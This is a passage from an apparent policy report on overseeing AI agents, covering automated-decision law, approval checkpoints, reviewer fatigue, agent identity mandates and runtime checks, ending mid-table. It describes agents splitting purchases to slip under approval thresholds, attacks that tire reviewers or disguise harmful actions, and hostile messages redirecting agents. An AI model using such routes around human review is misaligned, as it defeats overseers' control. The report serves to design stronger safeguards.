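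Britain inherited this rule but has loosened it. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) has let organisations automate most significant decisions, provided they tell the people affected and let them give their views, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

In Britain, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament did not define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations that settle the point for particular cases. The ICO proposed criteria in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. A reviewer should:

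- assess the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision they make about a person. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system does not count as involvement in its later decisions. Organisations should also record how the reviewer took part.

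A manager who presses "approve" for 200 job applicants in four hours has an average of 72 seconds for each. The ICO sets no minimum review time, so this pace alone doesn't determine whether the decisions are solely automated. If the manager never opens an application, they are. The employer has not necessarily broken the law in that case, but it owes the applicants the safeguards required for solely automated decisions, which it may not have prepared. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the ICO reviewed 30 employers and concluded that many were probably making solely automated recruitment decisions, often without realising it.

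The ICO's test does not cover software that only applies a simple rule a person has set. The ICO gives the example of a shop that accepts some types of payment card and rejects others. A refund agent that checks whether a receipt is less than 30 days old would probably also fall outside the test. An agent that judged from a customer's history whether they were likely to be dishonest would be making a decision, but the rules would apply only if that decision significantly affected the customer.

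The consultation on the draft guidance ran until 29 May (Gray and Lethaby, 2026). The guidance was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant.

### The AI Act and consumer law

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed for effective human oversight. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action.

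Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring human approval of an action in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. An inspector can check whether two people signed off much more easily than whether oversight was "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) singles out the Act's human oversight requirement as difficult to assess with traditional compliance testing. Article 14 will not apply to Annex III uses such as recruitment until December 2027.

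British consumer law has no equivalent of Article 14. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), the CMA tells businesses to keep "a human in the loop, actively checking" that an agent makes correct decisions. In its examples, which include an agent that processes refunds, someone with appropriate experience "regularly" reviews the agent's exchanges with customers and fixes the prompts if there is a problem. The business could pay hundreds of refunds between reviews without a human approving each one, so in the usual terminology the human is "on the loop" or "out of the loop" rather than in it.

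The law firm RPC, in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), notes that the guidance is not legally binding. The consumer law behind it is binding, and a business that breaks that law can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A business can therefore choose how often to review its agent, but it remains responsible for any refunds the agent wrongly refuses between reviews.

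None of these rules covers the battery purchase, so the company has to decide for itself whether a manager approves the order.

### Approval at chosen points

IMDA advises organisations to define checkpoints where an agent must stop for approval. It suggests four grounds: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour and limits that users set for themselves. Deleting data permanently would require approval because nobody can restore it. A delivery route twice as long as the median might require approval because it is unusual, even though the route can be changed later.

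Some companies already sell products that ask a person to approve certain actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The user confirms actions with real-world consequences, watches the agent on sensitive sites such as email, and cannot use it for some high-risk operations. Amazon Web Services lets a person approve a proposed action or take back control to change its details. Microsoft has argued to NIST that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

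IMDA recommends that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, and that reviewers be able to edit a complicated plan instead of just accepting or rejecting it. For high-risk actions, the reviewer might have to justify either decision in writing. If no supervisor is available, or no approval policy covers a new type of action, IMDA suggests that the system refuse by default. An agent that reaches a checkpoint at 3 a.m. would then wait until morning, so the deployer has to consider what problems the delay might cause.

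### The Dayos case

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation, used this approach when it replaced its own IT ticketing system with an AI agent. According to IMDA's case study, the company scored every type of ticket on three questions:

- **Severity:** how bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
- **Reversibility:** can someone undo the action?
- **Feasibility of oversight:** could a person realistically review each step?

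The scores put each type of ticket into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts once the user confirms; no engineer approves, but a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Account code updates, failed connections between systems | The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; a qualified engineer must approve it |
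| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | The agent does not act |

The user who confirms a Tier 1 action is the person who requested it. They can tell whether the new password works, but their confirmation doesn't stop an impostor from having somebody else's password reset. An engineer can reset the password again, but can't undo what the impostor did in the meantime. "Fully reversible" therefore describes the change to the account, not necessarily its consequences. Some actions are also hard to assign to a tier, since access requests are in Tier 1 and changes to permissions are in Tier 3.

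Dayos retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study is a useful example of how to sort actions, but it includes no error rates for any tier, so it isn't evidence that the sorting prevented harm. It's also unclear how Dayos used the answer to its third question. If nobody can review an action, a company could conclude either that the agent should act alone or that it shouldn't be given the task. Dayos seems to have based its decisions mainly on severity and reversibility.

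### The cost of review

If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to review each one, reviewing them all takes 500 hours of work a day. The table shows how the workload falls as the company sends fewer actions for review, assuming that a reviewer works for eight hours without a break.

| Share reviewed | Actions reviewed per day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
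|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 500 | 63 |
| 30%, as in Dayos's Tier 2 | 3,000 | 150 | 19 |
| 2% | 200 | 10 | 2 |

Even the 2 per cent rule takes one person more than a working day. It also requires an automatic check to pick the right 200 actions. If 100 of the 10,000 actions are harmful and the company chooses its 200 at random, reviewers will see about two of them. If the check finds 80 of the harmful actions, the other 20 go ahead without review.

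*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited. It compares a system that sends five actions a day to a human for approval with one that sends 500. At three minutes each, 500 requests would take 25 hours of review a day. A single reviewer working an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each. Requiring approval for more actions can therefore make a company less safe, because reviewers have less time for the dangerous ones.

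### Splitting a purchase to stay below a threshold

Suppose the battery buyer requires a manager's approval for any order above £5,000. The agent wants 500 batteries at £39.50 each, a total of £19,750, so it needs approval. If it instead places four orders of 125 with the same supplier, each costs £4,937.50, and the company spends the same total without a manager seeing any of the orders.

An agent may split an order without trying to evade the rule. If the software rejects the large order, the model may try smaller ones and find that they go through. A supplier's agent could also suggest smaller lots because they are easier to ship or because it has learned that they get accepted faster.

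The company could add up the orders and apply the limit to the total. A limit of £5,000 per supplier per day would catch the four orders, unless the agent placed them on four different days. A 30-day limit would catch those too, but not orders spread among four suppliers. A single 30-day limit across all agents and suppliers would close that gap, but a busy factory would soon exceed it, and then even the smallest purchase would need approval.

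A better rule would add up orders that belong to the same purchase, but someone would have to decide which orders those are. Four orders for identical batteries on one morning clearly belong together, while batteries on Monday and chargers on Thursday might not. Applying even a fixed £5,000 threshold would therefore take judgement. IMDA's ground of unusual behaviour could help here, since four nearly identical orders just under the limit are unusual.

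Approvals that cover a type of action have a similar weakness. In IMDA's case study of CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, a developer can permanently approve a type of command for a project. A developer might approve a command that downloads documentation, and the agent might later run a similar command that also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can require new approval when a command looks suspicious, even if the developer has already approved that type of command.

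### Whether reviewers catch errors

Anthropic has compared human reviewers with an automatic classifier in Claude Code, its coding agent. The website Hyrax reports that the human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

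If reviewers at the company with 10,000 actions performed this poorly, they would stop about 11 of the 80 harmful actions that reached them. The main reviewer would have handled 50 requests after two and a half hours. But the data on reviewer performance come from a coding tool, and someone who spends three minutes on each invoice may do much better than a programmer who wants to get back to work.

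Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour the automatic check. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, it announced that most of its plans would use the classifier by default and advertised the greater output of customers who had switched. Anthropic presents users' approval of 97 per cent of permission prompts as a sign that review can become habitual, but most of those commands were probably safe, so a careful reviewer would have approved most of them too. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is better evidence of fatigue because all the commands in that comparison were dangerous.

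Approval fatigue occurs when people stop paying attention to requests because they see so many. The same problem, often called consent fatigue, affects consumers who click through repeated requests for permission. Some agent users turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not tell them enough, for example because it showed a short command but not what the command would do to their files. Some reports fell into both groups. The study looked only at failures, so it can't measure how often approval worked.

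A better display does not necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. When shown the usual long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An employer that surveyed its reviewers after such a redesign might wrongly conclude that oversight had improved.

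The effort needed to reject an action also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Many approval screens create the same problem because accepting takes one click, while rejecting means explaining why or doing the task by hand. IMDA's idea of requiring a written justification for either answer would at least make the effort equal.

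Not every study finds that people defer to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested US military cadets and members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Reviewers who behaved this way would block some bad actions but also many good ones. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem that the AI fails to mention. That mistake may be more relevant when an agent presents a plausible order for approval.

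Experts seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four used experts on tasks in their field, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in or knowledge of. The survey suggests that some of the bias in earlier research came from participants who had little reason to try. An accountant responsible for the payments may well be more careful.

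An accountant reviewing the 150th request of the day is in a different situation from a participant in a short experiment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and it studies developers at work instead. The research supports the fairly narrow conclusion that frequent, uninformative requests produce poor review, and a company shouldn't assume its own reviewers are an exception. The research does not provide an error rate that a regulator could apply to invoices, refunds or job applications.

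### Measuring the reviewers

IMDA advises organisations to audit their reviewers by tracking response times and the override rate, which is the share of proposed actions that reviewers reject or change. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, and very short response times may indicate automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'.

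Rejection rates and response times are both easy to misread. If 1 per cent of requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer who sees 200 a day will reject two, and one who approves everything will reject none. This difference shrinks as the agent makes fewer mistakes. A reviewer who knows the response-time target can also meet it by opening a request and waiting, without reading it.

A company could test whether reviewers catch errors by occasionally inserting requests it knows to be wrong. Neither the override rate nor the response time measures this on its own. The software would have to ensure that approving a test request did not send the money. The tests would also add to reviewers' workload, and people may become suspicious of unusual requests for the wrong reason.

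Reviewers also depend on what the system shows them. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, which helps as long as the explanation is right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks designed to tire out reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. A reviewer deceived by such a summary could take the full three minutes and still approve a harmful action.

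### Should people delegate what they cannot review?

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on human approval for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (*Agents of change*, Breeden 2026). She was discussing agents that trade and shop, in a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, and named consent to multiple transactions as one of the unresolved issues. She suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw this as a potential shift from the Bank's long-held position that existing frameworks were sufficient.

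The arithmetic supports Breeden on high-volume work, and the evidence on fatigue suggests that having people approve every action might not be safe even if a company could afford it. But she did not argue that agents should act without limits, and her point is compatible with requiring approval for a few serious actions.

The opposite view is that people should not delegate tasks they cannot review, so the 500 hours of review are a reason to use fewer agents. Dayos follows a version of this principle in Tier 3, where the agent does nothing. EU data protection law also follows a version of it. An organisation that can't provide real human involvement in a significant decision about a person may not automate that decision unless one of the three exceptions applies.

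*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) offers some support for this caution, though it mainly criticises how companies design agents. It argues that developers measure speed and accuracy on tasks and neglect the needs of the people who oversee the agents. Users have to pursue their own goal while also checking the agent's steps, granting permissions and foreseeing consequences. If the design causes much of the fatigue, today's approval prompts may work poorly only because companies have built them badly, and their results don't prove that human review must fail. However, the interface study found that a thoughtful redesign did not make people more accurate.

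A ban on delegating any action that people can't review in time would be too strict. A bank that detects likely fraud may need to freeze an account within seconds, because the money could be gone before an employee responds. The freeze can seriously harm an innocent customer, but an employee can lift it an hour later. Under the UK rules, the bank could generally automate the freeze if it told the customer and offered a way to contest it.

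The stricter view is much more convincing when nobody can undo the action. If an agent permanently deletes a company's only copy of its records, a right to human intervention afterwards is of little use. The company can instead have people do the task, or make the agent's action reversible, for example by holding deleted records for 30 days.

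## Proving an agent's identity and authority

The supplier can't see the battery buyer's manager approve an order. It receives only a message ordering 500 batteries in the name of a known customer. The message could look the same whether it came from the customer's agent acting within its limits, the customer's agent exceeding its limits, or a fraudster's agent.

Banks face the same problem. Chia Der Jiun, head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, described it in his speech *Advancing the Future of Finance* on 19 November 2026 (Chia, 2026). *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports him as saying that a bank doesn't know whether an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is following its instructions. Many banks don't yet have terms or channels for agents, so some customers give agents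 their passwords, which Chia advised against.

Sharing a customer's password with an agent makes the problem worse, because the agent then looks like the customer. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that businesses may struggle to tell such an agent from a person, and that nobody can later establish who did what.

Companies make a similar mistake with their own systems. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that a rushed team connects through an existing account with broad purchasing rights. Within two weeks the agent has renewed contracts at outdated prices, placed orders without competition and changed suppliers' bank details. None of this would require a hacker or an unusual fault, because the account is genuine and the finance system accepts what comes from it.

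### Singapore's "know your agent" protocol

Chia announced that MAS would develop a common "know your agent" protocol for exchanging information between customers' agents and financial institutions. The name echoes "know your customer", the checks that banks already make on people who open accounts. MAS has listed the information a bank would receive but has not given the technical design, so the last column below gives one plausible way to check each item.

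| Information for the bank | In the battery purchase | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is | This purchasing agent, not a copy or an impostor | A secret key that only this agent holds |
| Whom it represents | The battery buyer | A link between the agent's key and the company's verified identity |
| What authority it has | It may place orders and start payments | The company's digital signature |
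| What mandate it works under | 500 batteries, £40 each, £20,000 in total | A comparison with the order |
| Its origin and reliability | Who built it and how well it works | The developer's signature for the origin; tests or a track record for reliability |

The first four items can mostly be checked against records. Reliability is much harder to prove because there is no agreed way to measure it. An agent that has ordered stationery correctly 10,000 times may still be bad at deciding when to move a company's cash, and a new version of its model could make its track record useless.

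A bank would use the answers to decide what an agent may do and on what terms (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). It could let one agent read balances and another pay invoices. Chia wanted stronger assurance for agents with more discretion or larger potential effects, so an agent that only reads balances might not need to prove much.

The protocol builds on a white paper about agents in finance that MAS published earlier in 2026. MAS also plans a sandbox with the Future of Finance Institute, where agents will use digital money to make payments and manage companies' cash. In the cash-management trial, a company would set its agent's mandate, while the bank would set its own controls and decide the terms for accepting each instruction. The bank could therefore refuse a payment that the company's mandate allowed.

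### How a signed mandate works

Most proposals for proving authority rely on digital signatures. A company keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the company signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. If an agent changed £20,000 to £200,000 in its mandate, the signature would no longer match.

For the battery purchase, the process could run as follows:

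1. The company writes the mandate and signs it. Besides the items, prices and approved suppliers, the file contains the agent's own public key, a serial number and an expiry time, say 5 p.m. on Friday.
2. The agent sends the mandate to the supplier with its order, and signs the order with its own private key. A thief who had copied only the mandate couldn't do this.
3. The supplier checks both signatures. It must also know that the first public key really belongs to the battery buyer, either because the two firms exchanged keys when they opened the account or because an organisation both trust vouches for it.
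4. The supplier compares the order with the mandate. The order for 500 batteries at £39.50 passes, but the sales agent's earlier offer of 600 would have failed.
5. The supplier checks that the mandate has not expired and looks up its serial number on a list of cancelled mandates. If the company cancelled at 10 a.m. and the supplier is using a copy of the list from 9 a.m., the order will still go through.
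6. To pay, the purchasing agent signs a narrower mandate for a separate payment agent, allowing one payment of £19,750 to this supplier by Friday. The bank checks the whole chain back to the company and confirms that the second mandate stays within the first.

The third step depends on institutions as well as mathematics. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) names several organisations working on it, including GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identity codes, and the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. A company code is a sensible starting point for purchases between businesses, because the supplier mainly needs to know whom to invoice.

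In the fourth step, the supplier can check the £20,000 limit against its own order, but it can't see what the agent has bought elsewhere. The agent could show the same valid mandate to two approved suppliers and spend £19,750 with each. Somebody has to keep a running total, and the buyer's bank is better placed to do that than either supplier.

The mandate also reveals the buyer's highest price. A sales agent that can read the £40 limit has little reason to accept £39.50, and the difference on 500 batteries is £250. The buyer could avoid this by showing the supplier only that the agent may buy batteries, and letting its own bank check the price. Cryptographic methods can also prove that a price is under a limit without revealing the limit, but both firms would need software that supports them.

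Google published the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with partners including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. The protocol uses signed mandates. If the shopper is present, the seller signs a cart listing the exact items and price, and the shopper then signs it as a "cart mandate". If the shopper will be away, they sign an "intent mandate" beforehand with conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent can buy when an offer meets those conditions. A "payment mandate" shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

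The battery company's mandate is close to an intent mandate. If a manager had to sign each final order, that would be closer to a cart mandate, which is better evidence because it identifies the exact purchase. But a manager would then have to spend time reviewing every order, and the signature would be valid even if the manager was too tired to check the order carefully.

### What NIST has produced

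NIST has mostly tried to adapt existing security standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper NIST published in February 2026, proposes a project to build and document working examples with commercially available technology. Candidates include OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to another without sharing a password, and SPIFFE, which issues identities to running programs.

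Booth and colleagues spend much of the paper asking questions, such as how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation, and how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The last question is difficult even inside one company. A purchasing agent will keep stopping if it has too few permissions, and it may use any extra ones in ways its owner didn't expect.

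The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's August post draws on them and mostly lists old mistakes that companies are repeating with agents. Developers often give an agent an API key, a long string of characters that lets whoever holds it use a service. The key doesn't prove who is using it, usually gives broad access, and may be stored unprotected in a settings file or a log. NIST recommends credentials that expire quickly, cover a narrow task and work only for the agent that received them.

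On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting such credentials from theft and misuse. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke access tokens, the temporary digital passes that software presents to a service (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The guidelines are written for federal agencies and cloud providers and are not specific to agents, but agents' tokens can leak too. On 27 October, NIST published its next piece specifically on agents, a second blog post titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project is still at an early stage. NIST has released a summary of the comments and accepts more on a rolling basis, according to the NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

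The first phase doesn't cover the battery supplier's problem. Booth and colleagues limited it to agents inside organisations, where the owner has more control, and left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. Starting there is reasonable, because a company that can't identify its own agents is unlikely to be able to prove anything about them to others, but it postpones the case where the two sides have the least reason to trust each other.

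### China's standard on connecting agents

China has gone further towards a complete system on paper. Its national standard, GB/Z 185-2026, has seven parts and is meant to let agents from different developers work together. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cites the state broadcaster CCTV's description of a "closed-loop system" with unified identity management for all AI agents. The Russian technology site iXBT gives more detail in *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The two accounts give different release dates, 26 June and 22 May.

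If the battery supplier followed the standard, it would register its sales agent and obtain a unique identity code. The agent would then receive credentials that other systems could use to check that it was genuine. Whoever managed the identity could suspend, restore or revoke it later. The standard also covers how agents find each other, so a purchasing agent could look for sales agents that offer batteries. Before dealing with each other, the two agents would authenticate each other, and each system would use the other's credentials and the result of the check to decide what access to give it. The agents could then exchange messages directly or in a group, and use outside tools.

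If an agent malfunctions, suspending its identity lets every party that checks the identity immediately refuse to deal with the agent. The ability to suspend identities also gives whoever runs the system a lot of power. A mistaken suspension could stop a company's purchasing, so the company would need a quick way to challenge it.

Access rights are less precise than a mandate, because a credential can admit an agent to a supplier's ordering system without limiting its spending to £20,000. The battery buyer would still want its own signed limits. The standard is a recommendation, and Darth Sahara notes that its influence will depend on adoption, compatibility testing and how it fits with international protocols. More than 70 organisations helped write it, which should help with adoption, at least inside China.

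### Registers of agents

A register could help a counterparty find out who is responsible for an agent. Proposals differ on who would keep it and what it would contain. The AI AGENT Act would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a register for consumers' agents. In *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, Vahtras (2026) proposes a registration framework to close what she calls the accountability gap.

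The US National Security Agency recommends that each organisation keep a private register of the agents it trusts and refuse any identity or key not on it, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article from the software vendor Permit.io. This is practical for a company's own agents and those of its regular suppliers, but it doesn't help the company verify agents from a new supplier.

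*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a working paper by Ruan (2026), proposes treating agents as legally identifiable business entities and recording their identities permanently on a blockchain. Ruan works for a foundation whose digital token would coordinate the system, so the proposal partly promotes the foundation's product. Permanent records would help investigators, but they would also preserve errors and make the people behind the agents easier to trace.

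All these schemes need a rule for what counts as one agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that engineers have often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. If the battery buyer's agent created 20 short-lived sub-agents for each order and placed 50 orders a day, a register of running copies would gain 1,000 entries a day from one company. Registering only the software would keep the list short, but thousands of companies might use the same product, so the entry wouldn't identify which of them had placed the order.

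Registering the deployer seems the better compromise for most purposes. The register would hold one entry and one public key for the company buying batteries, and that company would sign short-lived credentials for its own agents. A supplier could trace any of those agents to the company and invoice or sue it, and the register would not have to change every time an agent started or stopped.

### What a valid credential leaves open

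Suppose the factory stopped using one type of battery and nobody updated the purchasing agent's instructions. The agent orders 500 of those batteries from an approved supplier at £39.50. The signature is genuine, the mandate hasn't expired and the order is within every limit, so the supplier has no reason to refuse. The credential proves that the agent had authority to buy the batteries, even though the company no longer wanted them.

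An attacker can exploit the same gap. If a hostile message persuades a genuine agent to buy from the wrong approved supplier, the agent will still sign the order. Enterprise Security Tech, describing guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, reports that compromised agents with excessive permissions could approve payments or alter contracts while appearing legitimate in the audit logs. Stronger identity checks would not make those payments safer, and they would make the logs look more convincing.

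The company could write a more detailed mandate, with the exact part number and the production run that the batteries are for. The supplier's software can check the part number but not whether the production run still needs 500 batteries, because that information is in the buyer's systems. A mandate detailed enough to rule out every unwanted purchase would also leave the agent with nothing to decide.

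Booth and colleagues asked how an agent might convey the intent behind its actions. If an agent misunderstands its task and then writes an explanation of a purchase, the explanation will probably repeat the misunderstanding. Kotz reports that two industry groups also asked NIST for a clear distinction between what a person intended and what an agent did. Drawing that distinction means keeping the original instruction in the company's own words, so that someone can later compare it with the purchase.

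SpruceID, a company that builds digital identity software, told NIST that an agent needing more than its current permissions should send a request to a human or another authorised agent. The request should include enough context for an approver who did not watch the task to judge it later. This helps when an agent detects that it lacks permission. The agent buying obsolete batteries already has all the permissions it needs, so it would not send a request. Verifying identity can therefore only be the first step in checking an action before it takes effect. Contract law determines whether a valid mandate also binds the company.

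### Long chains and old credentials

Delegation gets harder to verify with each extra agent. The battery buyer's agent might hire a logistics firm's agent, which books a lorry through a carrier's agent, which asks a customs broker's agent to file the paperwork. The broker would have to check three mandates, each with its own expiry time and list of cancellations. WorkOS, which sells login software, tells developers that NIST's work still leaves open how to handle chains in which one agent calls a second and the second calls a third.

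A computer can check three signatures in a fraction of a second, but deciding whether each mandate is narrower than the one before is harder when different firms wrote them. If the first allows "delivery costs up to £500" and the second allows "standard freight services", a program can't tell whether the second stays within the first unless both firms use the same definitions. NIST points to a draft specification called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original authorisation along the chain and reduce the authority at each step.

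Giving each sub-agent a narrower mandate than its parent's does not limit what the sub-agents can spend in total. A purchasing agent authorised to spend £20,000 could give three sub-agents £10,000 each. Every sub-agent would have less authority than its parent, but together they could spend £30,000. The issuer has to subtract each grant from the parent's remaining budget, as a bank subtracts withdrawals from an account balance.

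Credentials also tend to outlast the job. If the batteries arrive on Wednesday and the mandate runs until Friday, the agent is still authorized to buy batteries for two days after they are needed. Making the mandate valid for only one order fixes this case. For continuing work, the usual solution is a token that expires within minutes, so that a stolen copy soon becomes useless. An agent using five-minute tokens would need 288 a day, which software can easily request. But if the service that issues the tokens went down, every agent that depends on it would stop.

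After the company cancels the purchasing agent's mandate, the payment agent could still hold a valid token derived from it. Either the bank must check the whole chain of authority at the time of payment, or the company must accept that payments can continue until the last token expires. The second option is probably fine for a £50 order, but it isn't acceptable when the company's entire cash balance is at risk.

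### Incompatible schemes, privacy and competition

A Chinese sales agent with a national identity code might one day deal with a company whose Singapore bank uses the "know your agent" protocol. The bank may not be able to read the code, and even if it can, it has to decide whether to trust the organisation that issued it. Software can translate between formats fairly easily, but trust requires an agreement between the issuers, or at least a bank willing to take the risk. Companies that trade across borders may end up registering the same agent several times, and small companies will find the cost hardest to bear.

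Flanagan is more worried about privacy. A person might ask an agent to find a flight under a certain price that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that sees only a search for flights learns much less than one that receives the full instruction. If the agent also used the same identifier with a pharmacy, a recruiter and a landlord, anyone who combined their records could learn a lot about the user.

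One reply is that a service often doesn't need the person's name. Flanagan notes that an agent can prove it has authority to do something without identifying who gave it that authority. An airline needs a valid payment and the passenger's travel details, but a price comparison site may need to know only that the agent isn't attacking it. Agents could also use a different identifier with each service, and a trusted third party could reveal the user's identity only if there were a dispute. That party would hold the combined record that Flanagan fears, so it would also need strict limits. Users still couldn't be anonymous to a bank, which must know its customers.

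Compulsory identification could also harm competition. Flanagan observes that an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some existing business models. A shop that could recognise such agents could block them, slow them down or show them higher prices. Identification that lets a bank stop an impostor would also help a dominant platform keep out a rival's agent. The AI AGENT Act addresses this by pairing registration with a right of access to certain large platforms, which is better for new developers than registration alone.

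Voluntary schemes pose less risk to privacy and competition, but people may not use them. NIST concedes that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. The FIDO Alliance is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes that work as being in its early phases. Until such credentials are ready, a customer who wants an agent to pay a bill can type in a password in a few seconds, and the bank will see an ordinary login.

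## Checking an action before it is carried out

A runtime check automatically tests each action after an agent has decided on it and before any software carries it out. It can catch problems that a valid credential doesn't reveal, such as whether the agent has already used up its budget. Monitoring often finds a problem only after the harm has begun. In March, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*. Kolt (2026), a law review article, warns that monitoring might not work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A runtime check can work from the proposed action alone, without interpreting how the agent chose it.

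### Singapore's SAFR white paper

The most detailed official proposal for such a check is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper that MAS published with industry on 3 July 2026. SAFR is meant for agents that act on their own, for example by starting payments, submitting trading orders, approving credit or settling insurance claims. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists the eight companies that helped develop it: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

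SAFR is not regulatory guidance, and it does not state what supervisors expect of banks or indicate what future guidance will require, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out. MAS does not run a SAFR service, so each bank would have to build or buy its own. MAS is separately finalising guidelines on AI risk management, and it told Parliament on 5 August that these cover agents. The guidelines will set out principles instead of fixed technical rules.

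The white paper responds to a gap in banks' controls. Banks test a model before they deploy it and audit the results later, but often nothing checks an action when the agent proposes it. When a system does refer an action to a person, it may just send an email or flag it on a dashboard, with no deadline and no record of the answer. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) quotes the paper at length on these points, but the article is partly an advertisement for Treblle, which sells software that monitors traffic between programs.

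### From a proposed action to an outcome

Under SAFR, every proposed action comes with a structured record, called a governance envelope, of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. The envelope also lists the tools the agent used, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed. For a battery order, it might contain the supplier, quantity and price, the factory's forecast, and the three quotations the agent compared.

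Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that process this record. First, the agent identity component compares the agent with its entry in a register. This is an internal check by the bank, whereas the "know your agent" protocol is for customers' agents.

The controls repository holds rules from the bank's policies, regulation, product terms and the user's mandate. Some, such as a limit on total exposure, are deterministic, meaning that the same facts always give the same answer. Others deal with problems specific to AI, such as whether the evidence in the envelope is good enough, and often produce only a probability.

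The disposition engine applies the relevant rules and chooses one of four outcomes. The examples below show how the battery buyer might use them.

| Outcome | What happens | Example | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
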